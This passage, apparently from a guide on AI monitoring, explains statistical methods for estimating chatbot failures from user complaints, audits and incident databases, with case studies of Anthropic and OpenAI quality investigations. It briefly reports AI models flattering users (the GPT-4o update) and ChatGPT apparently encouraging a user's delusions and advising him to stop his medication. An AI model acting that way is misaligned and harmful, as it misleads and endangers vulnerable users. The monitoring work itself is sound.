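| Detector | Obvious failures found | Hidden failures found | Also reported by users | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
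| Equally good at both kinds | 25% | 25% | 749 | 42,800 |
| Better at obvious failures | 70% | 10% | 1,712 | about 18,700 |
| Better at hidden failures | 10% | 30% | 428 | 74,900 |

A detector that finds the same failures as users makes the estimate too low, and one that mostly finds failures users miss makes it too high. Separate estimates for obvious and hidden failures would be right in all three rows if the detector and the users were independent within each kind. A detector that looks up citations might be nearly independent of users for false citations but useless for bad advice that flatters the user.

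Replacing the users with a second detector doesn't guarantee independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one item in the whole test. The average pairwise correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. If two detectors each found half of the 42,800 failures and their misses had that correlation, the estimate would be about 30,800.

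Doerfler and colleagues describe using a random sample as the second list. The sample is independent by design, so the method works however unrepresentative the other list is. It also lets the analyst avoid relying on a small overlap between the lists. Suppose reviewers check 2,500 random answers and find 107 failures. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 53,500 failures if users had reported six of the 107, and about 35,700 if they had reported nine. Doerfler and colleagues instead use what is essentially the two-part audit. They add the known reported failures to a scaled-up count of the unreported ones in the sample, which gives about 43,400 failures in the first case and 42,200 in the second.

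### Two medical examples

Medical researchers often compare a reporting system with a source that finds cases in another way. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) examined intussusception, a bowel obstruction, in infants who had received a rotavirus vaccine. It compared reports to VAERS with cases from two studies of the vaccine's safety. The researchers used only the 19 states and seven months that all three sources covered, so that all three drew on the same set of cases. They matched infants by birth date, sex, state, and dates of vaccination and diagnosis.

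They found 84 cases and 35 matches, which gave the 47% reported share mentioned earlier. In the combined data, the risk of intussusception three to seven days after vaccination was 22.7 times the normal level, similar to the results of the two studies. Intussusception suits the method well because, unlike most false answers from language models, it has obvious symptoms.

In *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (2021), Rolland, Garnier and colleagues applied the Chapman formula to cases at a French university hospital. They searched two years of diagnosis codes, had experts review the records, and found 460 cases of sudden kidney damage caused by drugs. The national drug-safety database had 67 cases from the hospital, of which 59 were also among the 460. The formula gives (461 × 68 ÷ 60) − 1, or about 521 cases in total, of which staff had reported 12.9%.

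The total may be too low, because the reported patients were sicker and serious cases are probably more likely to get a diagnosis code. But the error is limited, because the code search found 59 of the 67 reported cases (88%). Even if it had found only 70% of the unreported ones, the total would be about 640 and the reported share 10.5%. The invented chatbot's estimate is much more sensitive to this kind of error, because each of its user channels finds at most a fifth of the noticed failures.

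### Repeat reports of the same problem

Operators can also learn from several reports of one problem through a single channel. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, developed a method for analysing the requests that residents send to city governments about problems such as potholes and fallen trees. A neighbourhood with few requests may have few problems or few people who report them. Liu and colleagues proved that an analyst who discards duplicate reports can't tell which is the case from the reports that remain.

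With duplicates, the first report establishes that a problem exists, and later reports show how quickly people report a problem of that kind. The method has three main steps:

1. For each problem, start counting just after the first report.
2. Stop when the city inspects or repairs it, or after a fixed limit such as 100 days.
3. Divide all the later reports by all the days of observation.

The first report of each problem has to be left out because every problem in the data has at least one report, so counting it would make people look quicker to report than they are.

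Suppose a city observes 100 fallen branches for a combined 1,000 days after their first reports and receives 200 more reports. The rate is 0.2 reports per branch per day. If reports arrive independently at this constant average rate (a Poisson process), a new branch would wait five days on average for its first report, and the chance that nobody reports a branch that lies there for ten days is e^(−0.2 × 10), or about 14%.

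Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. They estimated that a typical hazardous tree took 2.2 days to be reported in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to see, took 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. They checked the method on damage from a storm in August 2020, because they knew when that damage occurred. When they grouped incidents by predicted delay, the average predictions correlated closely with the actual delays (0.88). For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is better for comparing kinds of problem than for estimating when a particular incident occurred.

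The estimated delays also depend on how the model handles problems with only one report. It assumes that about two-thirds of problems could never have received a second report, perhaps because an official had put up a notice. Without this assumption, the estimated reporting rate would be roughly a third as high.

### Which chatbot failures have repeat reports

The method could work for a chatbot when many users see the same fault. Liu and colleagues suggest using it for software bugs, which some false answers resemble. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong phone number for a popular helpline. After the first report, it gives that number 2,000 more times before the operator fixes it, and 40 more users report it, so the reporting rate is 2% per wrong answer. The calculation uses the number of answers instead of the number of days because users can't report a fault they haven't seen.

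The operator could then estimate how many similar faults users never reported. If each faulty answer has a 2% chance of being reported, a fault that appears 50 times has a 36% chance of getting no reports. If users reported 70 faults that each appeared this often, there were probably about 110 in total.

A chatbot's fault can come and go, unlike a pothole. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt can produce good answers in a few trials and fail in later ones. If 2,000 people asked for the helpline but only 600 got the wrong number, the 40 reports would imply a reporting rate of 6.7%. The operator therefore has to count the wrong answers in the log, not just the questions.

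The method can't be used for a one-off false answer, such as an invented quotation in one student's essay. Only one person saw it, so a second independent report is impossible. More complaints from that student wouldn't be independent, nor would complaints from people who read about the error in a viral post. Liu and colleagues similarly exclude private problems, such as bed bugs in an apartment, because the people who might report them are likely to talk to each other.

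Grouping different failures together doesn't solve this problem. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that a few recurring patterns account for most language-model failures, but the collections it cites have only about 8 to 20 categories each. Two users who get different wrong answers to unit conversions have seen the same kind of error but not the same fault, so treating their complaints as repeat reports would overstate the reporting rate.

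Comparing two channels also can't count faults that users don't recognise. If a thousand people believe the same invented statistic, none of them will report it through either channel.

### AI incidents

There appears to be no published study that uses capture-recapture or repeat reports to estimate the number of AI incidents or of failures experienced by chatbot users. The nearest use in language-model research is *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which estimates how many distinct parts of a prompt a search has yet to discover. It uses a method that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984. In Chao's method, the number of unseen items is at least

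(items seen once)² ÷ (2 × items seen twice)

An operator could try this with shared faults. If users reported 60 faults exactly once and 20 exactly twice, there would be at least 90 more that nobody had reported. This is a minimum because faults that are unusually hard to notice rarely appear in either count.

A two-list estimate could be tried on public incident databases. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218. If 1,000 incidents were in both, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total number of incidents would be about 13,500.

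But the two databases aren't independent. Like the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database gets its cases mainly from the news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains. An incident that makes headlines is likely to enter both, which makes the estimate too low. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that incident databases also overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries.

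Missed matches would instead make the estimate too high. The databases define incidents slightly differently, and both sometimes combine related events into one entry. If these differences caused half of the 1,000 matches to be missed, the estimate would double to about 27,000. Even with perfect matching, the estimate would mostly describe incidents that journalists could have covered.

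## Telling a change in failures from a change in reporting

Operators often need to know whether a chatbot is getting worse more urgently than they need its exact failure rate. They can learn this from reports even when they don't know the reported share, as long as the share stays the same. Between any two months with the same number of answers,

ratio of valid reports = ratio of failures × ratio of reported shares

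If users report the same share of failures in both periods, a rise from 3,000 valid reports to 3,600 means 20% more failures, whether that share is 7% or 2%.

The difficulty is that a change in the share produces the same counts as a change in failures. Suppose a news story makes users of the invented deployment more willing to complain, and the reported share rises from 7% to 14%. Reported failures double, although the failure rate is still 4.28%. Several other events would produce the same number of reports:

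| What happened | Failures | Reported share | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary month | 42,800 | 7% | about 3,000 |
| Reporting doubled | 42,800 | 14% | about 6,000 |
| Failures doubled | 85,600 | 7% | about 6,000 |
| Both rose by 41% | 60,500 | 9.9% | about 6,000 |
| Failures fell by a third and reporting tripled | 28,500 | 21% | about 6,000 |

With the old multiplier of 14.3, an operator would estimate about 85,600 failures in each of the last four rows. Checking the complaints wouldn't help, because all 6,000 in each row describe real failures.

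### What changes the reported share

Common events can move the share in either direction:

- **News.** People who read about a fault start looking for it. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of methods in drug safety, also describes a "ripple effect", in which publicity about one drug raises reports about similar ones. A story about one company's chatbot might do the same for its competitors.
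- **A new button or rule.** In Germany, reports about drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) grew between 2017 and 2018. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes this to a law that changed which non-serious reports companies had to forward. Most of the extra reports were non-serious or came from consumers.
- **New users.** They may not know where the feedback button is, or what the chatbot could do last month.
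- **A model release.** Users may examine a new model more closely.
- **Automation.** A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) pointed out that people see a drop in quality when they work with a coding agent directly, but may not notice it in an automated process until several tasks later.

### Evidence on stimulated reporting

Drug researchers have looked for stimulated reporting after safety warnings, and the results differ widely between drugs. A well-known case concerns statins, which lower cholesterol but can cause a dangerous breakdown of muscle. Drug and Device Law Blog (2008), written by defence lawyers, summarises a study in which heavy publicity more than doubled voluntary reports about the same drug. Between statins with the same risk, the effect of publicity reached 500% to 600%.

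Moore, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories and Reporting*, examined 16 FDA warnings. They compared reports from the two years before each warning with reports from the year after it, leaving out the quarter in which the warning was issued. After four warnings, the odds that a report about the drug mentioned the harm in question rose by a factor of 3.9 to 40.6. Three warnings were followed by smaller increases and seven by no significant change. The data for the other two were unusable.

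The factor of 40.6 is for pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, and bladder cancer. Before the warning, 63 of 700 reports about the drug mentioned bladder cancer, and afterwards 1,351 of 1,687 did. Bladder cancer reports rose from about 8 to 338 per quarter, while all other reports stayed at 80 to 84. The drug can hardly have become 40 times as dangerous in a year, so most of the rise must be due to reporting.

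The extra reports may still be true. More than 10,000 people later sued over bladder cancer, and Moore and colleagues think lawyers' advertisements probably made patients more aware of such harms. They add that mass lawsuits can also reflect serious and widespread harm. Some new reports may describe cases that nobody would have reported before the warning.

Other studies found little or no overall effect. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared real FDA alerts for 43 drugs with sham alerts dated five quarters earlier. Reports rose by at least half over the next two quarters after 7 of the real alerts and 7 of the sham ones. But each sham period came shortly before the real alert, when reports may already have been rising and may have helped prompt it, so the comparison could hide some stimulated reporting.

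Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, studied 11 medicines added to a European list for closer monitoring. They found a gradual increase in reports, but no immediate jump for any of the medicines.

Most warnings have little effect on reporting, but a few have a huge effect. So when complaints double after a news story, an operator can't tell from that alone whether the story caused the increase.

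### The Weber effect

Reports can also decline because attention fades. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described how British reports about a class of anti-inflammatory drugs increased for about two years after approval and then declined. This pattern, known as the *Weber effect*, came from reports of mild reactions, while doctors reported serious ones at a fairly constant rate. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were supposed to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, which may explain the timing.

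The Weber effect seems to be uncommon in newer data. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) analysed 334,984 reports about 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports usually increased for about three quarters and then levelled off. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a decline after the second year, only six showed one. The researchers didn't know how many people took each drug, so if sales were growing, a steady count could hide a fall in the share of adverse events that were reported. However, they cite another study that allowed for usage and also found no Weber effect. *Diverging Safety Signals* studied three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy and found the pattern in one.

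It is safer to compare reports from a new model's first month with those from the previous model's first month than with those from the previous model's tenth, because both first months include whatever extra attention a launch attracts.

### Comparing the mix of complaints

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by looking at the mix of complaints instead of the number. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 thumbs-down in the invented deployment are for a new model and 4,000 are for older ones:

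| | Invented citations | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Older models | 90 | 3,910 | 4,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), a common disproportionality statistic, compares the share of each row that concerns invented citations:

PRR = (60 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (90 ÷ 4,000) = 6% ÷ 2.25% ≈ 2.7

The 95% range is about 1.9 to 3.7, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection* (Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres, 2023) counts a result as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chi-square is at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from an identical mix, and here it is about 39.

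This result is a good reason to check a sample of the new model's citations, but it doesn't prove that the model invents more of them. Schachtman's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting* quotes a similar warning about drugs from a European Medicines Agency guideline: a disproportionate number of reports "does not imply any kind of causal relationship".

A PRR of 2.7 also doesn't mean that users report invented citations 2.7 times as often per answer, because the formula contains no count of answers. The same reports are consistent with very different rates, depending on how the million answers were divided between the models:

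| Answers from new model | Answers from older models | Citation reports per 100,000 answers, new model | Citation reports per 100,000 answers, older models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 800,000 | 30 | 11 | 2.7 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 12 | 18 | 0.67 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 7.5 | 45 | 0.17 |

In the second row, users complain about citations a third less often per answer with the new model. Citations make up a larger share of its complaints only because other complaints fell even more. An operator knows how many answers each model gave and should compare complaints per answer. But the ratios in the last column still compare reports, so they equal the ratio of failure rates only if users report the same share of invented citations for both models.

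The PRR has one advantage, which is that it stays the same when complaints of every kind rise by the same proportion. If publicity doubled all complaints about the new model, 120 of 2,000 reports would concern citations, and the PRR would still be 2.7. But publicity about citations in particular would raise the PRR, as publicity about bladder cancer did for pioglitazone.

Many reports of one problem can hide a signal about another. Suppose a bug makes the new model forget earlier messages, and users send 2,000 extra reports about it. The 60 citation reports are now 2% of 3,000, so their PRR falls to 0.9 and the signal disappears, although the citations haven't changed. Removing the 2,000 reports and recalculating the PRR restores the signal.

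This happened on a large scale with covid vaccines. Montes-Grajales and colleagues found that the vaccines accounted for 49.2% of the reports that VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, received in 2021. Across three databases, headache was disproportionately common in the reports on 387 drugs when the researchers excluded the vaccine reports, but on only 221 when they included them.

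A few heavily reported drugs can similarly hide signals for other drugs. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* used 34 drugs as negative controls in a study of bone death. Their median reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the PRR, should have been about 1 but was 0.16. It rose to 0.44 after the researchers removed reports about the drugs that dominated the data. Such strong masking may be unusual, because *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events.

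### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of how it investigated complaints that Claude had got worse. In both cases the users were right, and the company took weeks to find out why.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that some users began to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, the company had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

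That bug appeared on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word.

The first bug initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it distributed requests between servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The share of users affected can be far higher than the share of requests.

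A calculation with the invented deployment suggests why the early complaints didn't stand out. Suppose 0.8% of answers come from the wrong servers and fail twice as often as usual. That adds about 340 failures a month, of which users report 24. A monthly count of 3,000 reports can vary by about 110 in either direction by chance, so the operator wouldn't notice 24 more. If 16% of answers were affected for a whole month, the operator would notice the roughly 480 extra reports.

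The 24 extra reports would be much easier to detect if the operator recorded which server produced each answer. The affected servers would normally account for 24 valid reports a month and would now have 48, an increase that would rarely happen by chance.

Anthropic lists several reasons for the delay:

- Its evaluations weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.
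- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback.
- The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.
- Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its infrastructure.

By then the complaints were also getting publicity. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes developers sharing poor results on Reddit, X and YouTube in late August, along with speculation that Anthropic was throttling its models. Failures and publicity were rising at the same time, and Anthropic's account doesn't include the number of complaints, so outsiders can't estimate how much of the jump came from failures and how much from publicity.

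### Claude Code in 2026

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers three changes to the software around the model:

| Change | Started | Reversed or fixed | Which users it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March | 7 April | Most users, who kept the new default |
| A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | People who resumed a session after more than an hour |
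| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | Users of three models |

Anthropic gives no percentages of requests or users. It began investigating complaints in early March and fixed the last problem almost seven weeks after the first change. Again, it couldn't at first tell the complaints from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

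Each change got through testing for a different reason. Anthropic knew from testing that less reasoning made Claude slightly less capable. It judged this acceptable because answers came faster, but users disagreed. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so finding and confirming the cause took over a week. The length limit passed several weeks of tests before one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop.

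Small drops are hard to detect in any test. If the 3% was a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming each version got different tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce that number.

Sorting the complaints by topic could have misled the investigators, too. Some users reported reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the deletion bug also caused this, because it forced the system to process old text again. Those reports would probably have gone into a category for billing or limits, although they were evidence of the same fault.

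Meanwhile, many things could have changed the share of failures that users reported. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an influx of new users, repeated outages and stricter usage limits. An analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, was also circulating widely before Anthropic explained the causes. Later, Fortune (2026) reported that several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. If the users most likely to complain leave, a smaller share of failures gets reported, and complaints can decrease before anyone fixes the problem.

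Laurenzo's analysis was more informative than a count of complaints because it measured what Claude did across 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). Laurenzo found that Claude had begun reading less code before editing it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data because Anthropic had stopped displaying Claude's full reasoning.

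InfoQ concluded that the symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic later found, though Anthropic hadn't verified every claim. The timing fits less well, because the shift Laurenzo found began in late February, before the first of the three changes. An outsider also can't randomly sample everyone's sessions. But an operator could track such behaviour across all its logs, and the result wouldn't depend on who chose to complain.

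Anthropic says it was able to find the problems because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. The details in these reports seem to have been more useful than the number of reports.

### A rise without one large cause

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation at OpenAI that had a different result. Complaints about the company's coding agent, Codex, increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025. The Codex team saw no immediate sign of a problem in its own use or main product metrics, and after a week of full-time work it had found no single large fault.

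It did find smaller ones. One bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Users were also running more sessions that were so long that Codex had to summarise them and start again from the summary, which reduces accuracy.

During the investigation, the team added options to the feedback command and encouraged people to use it, so feedback counts from before and after the change aren't comparable. The new version clearly helped with diagnosis, because engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer.

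### What to do when reports rise

Operators can prepare for these situations with a *control chart*, a graph of the report rate over time with limits marking its normal variation. The invented deployment gives about 250,000 answers a week and gets 1,250 thumbs-down, or 0.5%. Suppose the weekly count had a standard deviation of 60 during a stable period. Limits three standard deviations from the average would be 1,070 and 1,430, or 0.43% and 0.57% of answers. If reported failures doubled while mistaken clicks stayed the same, the count would rise to about 2,000 a week, far above the upper limit.

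With limits this wide, chance alone should cause a false alarm about once in 370 weeks. Separate charts for each model, server group and type of complaint can reveal problems that don't show up in the total, but 50 charts would produce a false alarm about every seven weeks. A count below the lower limit also needs investigating, since users may complain less when they enjoy flattery, as some did with the GPT-4o update.

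After an alarm, the operator should look for a cause in reporting:

- Did the feedback form, the complaint detector or the rules for logging tickets change?
- Was there a news story or a viral post?
- Does the rise remain among long-standing users who still have the same interface?
- Did thumbs-up, or complaints about something unrelated, rise by the same proportion?

If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both doubled, users are probably just giving more feedback. But the model may also be failing more often. In late August 2025, viral posts about Claude would have seemed a good explanation for more complaints, but the number of requests going to the wrong servers had also risen sharply. The operator should therefore also check a dated list of every recent change to the model, its instructions and its infrastructure.

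The next step is to audit a small random sample of answers from before and after the rise. The operator can do this even if nobody planned it, because the log contains the old answers. Reviewers should see the two sets mixed together, without dates. They should judge the answers users received, because rerunning old questions in fresh sessions would miss a bug like the one that affected only resumed sessions. If privacy rules restrict access to unreported conversations, the operator needs to have a lawful way to sample them in place before an alarm occurs.

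The number of checks depends on how small a change the operator wants to detect. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4.28%:

| New failure rate | Increase | Checks in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 8.56% | 100% | about 500 |
| 6.42% | 50% | about 1,700 |
| 5.14% | 20% | about 9,600 |

Suppose reported failures have doubled, and reviewers find 21 failures among 500 answers from before the rise. If they find 43 among 500 answers from after it, failures have probably doubled too, and the operator should look for the fault and reverse recent changes. If they find 22, users are probably reporting a larger share of failures instead. The 95% range for the change in the failure rate would then run from a fall of 2.3 percentage points to a rise of 2.7, which rules out a doubling but not a 50% increase.

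When a change in reporting is the likely explanation, the operator should stop using the old multiplier, remeasure the reported share with a full two-part audit, and set new limits on the chart.

If the audit is inconclusive, the decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Reversing a recent change is often easy, and it makes sense to do so while reviewers check more answers. In September 2025, Anthropic reversed a change to Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though it hadn't been able to reproduce the bug in that model.

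## Estimating rare and severe harm from complaints and incident reports

Random audits work well for ordinary failures in the hypothetical deployment, which make up about 4% of its answers. Severe harm can be thousands of times rarer. Suppose ten of the month's million answers, or one in 100,000, recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. A random audit will almost certainly miss all ten, so the operator needs another way to find them.

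### How many checks a rare harm needs

An audit that finds no cases still gives an upper limit on how common they are. If a harm occurs in a share p of answers, the chance of finding none in n random answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, np must be 3, which gives

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

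| Answers checked, no cases found | Upper limit | Most cases there could plausibly be in a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If an audit of 2,500 answers finds no dangerous doses, the operator can conclude only that there were probably fewer than 1,200 that month, although the true number was ten. This limit assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous dose they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles from 3 ÷ n to 6 ÷ n, where n is the number of answers audited.

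Reviewers would have to check 300,000 answers to expect three cases. At ten minutes each, this would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Three cases would still give a very imprecise rate, with a 95% range of about 2 to 29 per million answers.

### Searching with a classifier

A classifier, a program that checks every answer and flags the suspicious ones, can greatly reduce this work. Suppose it flags nine of the ten dangerous doses (a sensitivity of 90%) and correctly passes 99.9% of the other answers (a specificity of 99.9%). It also wrongly flags about 0.1% of the million answers, or 1,000. Reviewers can check all 1,009 flagged answers in about 170 hours and confirm the nine real cases.

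An operator who counted the flags without reviewing them would overestimate the harm about a hundredfold. The table shows how much the number of flags depends on specificity.

| Specificity | Answers flagged | Real cases among them | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 99.99% | about 110 | 9 | 8% |

Even the best classifier in the table is wrong about 11 of every 12 answers it flags, because harmless answers outnumber dangerous ones by 100,000 to one.

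Reviewers can remove the false alarms, but they also need to allow for cases the classifier missed. Dividing the nine confirmed cases by the sensitivity of 90% gives the right total, ten. But the operator has to measure sensitivity on known cases, which may be few. If the classifier caught 18 of 20 known cases, the 95% range for its sensitivity would be about 68% to 99%, so the total would be between 9 and 13. The known cases may also be unusually easy to find, especially if they came from complaints.

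Checking a random sample of unflagged answers doesn't help much, because the rule of three applies again. If reviewers find nothing in 2,000 of them, there could still be about 1,500 missed cases among the other 997,000. Starting with the answers that came closest to being flagged works better. If reviewers check a random 5,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged answers and find nothing, there are probably no more than 12 cases in that group. They would still know very little about the remaining 979,000.

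User reports can reveal some of these missed cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. If a user complains about a dangerous dose that the classifier passed, the operator can search the log for similar answers and add them to the test set.

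Combining results from related products also makes rare problems easier to detect. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, recommend that hospitals use automated screening followed by human review, and that they group tasks by the ability they require. They imagine a hospital with three tools that summarise medical records. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, and the hospital sees the pattern only when it looks at all three together.

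Suppose each tool in their example normally gets two flags a month and now gets five. For one tool, chance alone would produce at least five flags in about 5% of months, so the hospital might ignore the increase. Together, the tools have 15 flags instead of the usual six, and chance alone would produce at least 15 in only about 0.1% of months.

### OpenAI's estimates and the FTC's complaints

OpenAI has used automated detection to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. The shares in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column is each share multiplied by 800 million, the approximate number of weekly users given in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

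| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | about 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them twice. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

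OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates significantly, and that catching a useful share of cases means accepting some false alarms. Correcting for detector errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula shows how large the effect can be. If the detector wrongly flagged just 0.05% of unaffected users and missed no real cases, only about 160,000 people a week would have shown signs of psychosis or mania. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the number would have been about 1.1 million. OpenAI's post doesn't give the detector's sensitivity or specificity.

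Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, are far less numerous. For Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, journalists requested a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. Some described delusions that ChatGPT had apparently encouraged. Others were about bad instructions for feeding a puppy, subscriptions that were hard to cancel, and scam websites posing as ChatGPT.

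The figures of 1.2 million people and 93 complaints measure different things, so dividing the first by the second, which gives about 12,900, doesn't show how many people were harmed for each one who complained.

The main problem is that a user can show signs of distress without the model having failed. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may get a good answer, and may have had those thoughts long before opening the app. To count failures, an analyst would need to know how many of these people received a bad answer. OpenAI estimates that it reduced the rate of inadequate answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate itself. That reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

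OpenAI says that the error rates from its tests don't represent ordinary use, because it chose conversations that were likely to cause failures. Its new model gave acceptable answers in 91% of these difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad answer, and the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

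The figures also cover different periods, one week for the 1.2 million people and a year for the 93 complaints. The yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

The populations differ too. OpenAI's estimates cover ChatGPT users in general, while the FTC is an American agency and all the complaints Gizmodo published came from the United States. Some of the people who complained weren't the affected users. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having delusions, not to take his medication. She hadn't been able to find a phone number for OpenAI. A relative like her also can't click the thumbs-down button without access to the conversation.

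Finally, nobody has verified the complaints. The FTC removed personal details before releasing them, so Gizmodo couldn't check individual cases. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a separate request that produced roughly 200 unverified complaints about several AI companies. Some of these complaints were about cryptocurrency services that people had confused with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

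A valid estimate of the share of failures that get reported would need both counts to cover the same kind of failure, the same users and the same period. For example, reviewers could confirm a set of harmful answers given to American users over one year, then find out how many of those users had complained to the FTC. OpenAI would probably have to contact the users, because the public versions of the complaints don't identify anyone. Contacting people about a mental health crisis would raise privacy and safety problems.

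The complaints are more useful for finding types of harm to investigate. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses them to direct its investigations and to inform consumers about fraud trends. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on one such inquiry into AI companies in September 2026. News of the inquiry could prompt more complaints (stimulated reporting).

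### Public incident databases

Researchers without access to a company's logs often use public incident databases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of incidents in such a database could rise because of more harm per use, more use or more reporting.

One study tested how well the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news stories, tracks accidents involving self-driving cars. California provides an unusually good comparison because companies testing these cars on its public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties.

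Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, so one count explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which still wasn't statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues then used each source separately to classify each month into a phase, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This is strong evidence against using news-based counts to follow trends, although some of the mismatch may arise because the AI Incident Database also includes incidents outside California and ones involving Teslas, which had human supervisors.

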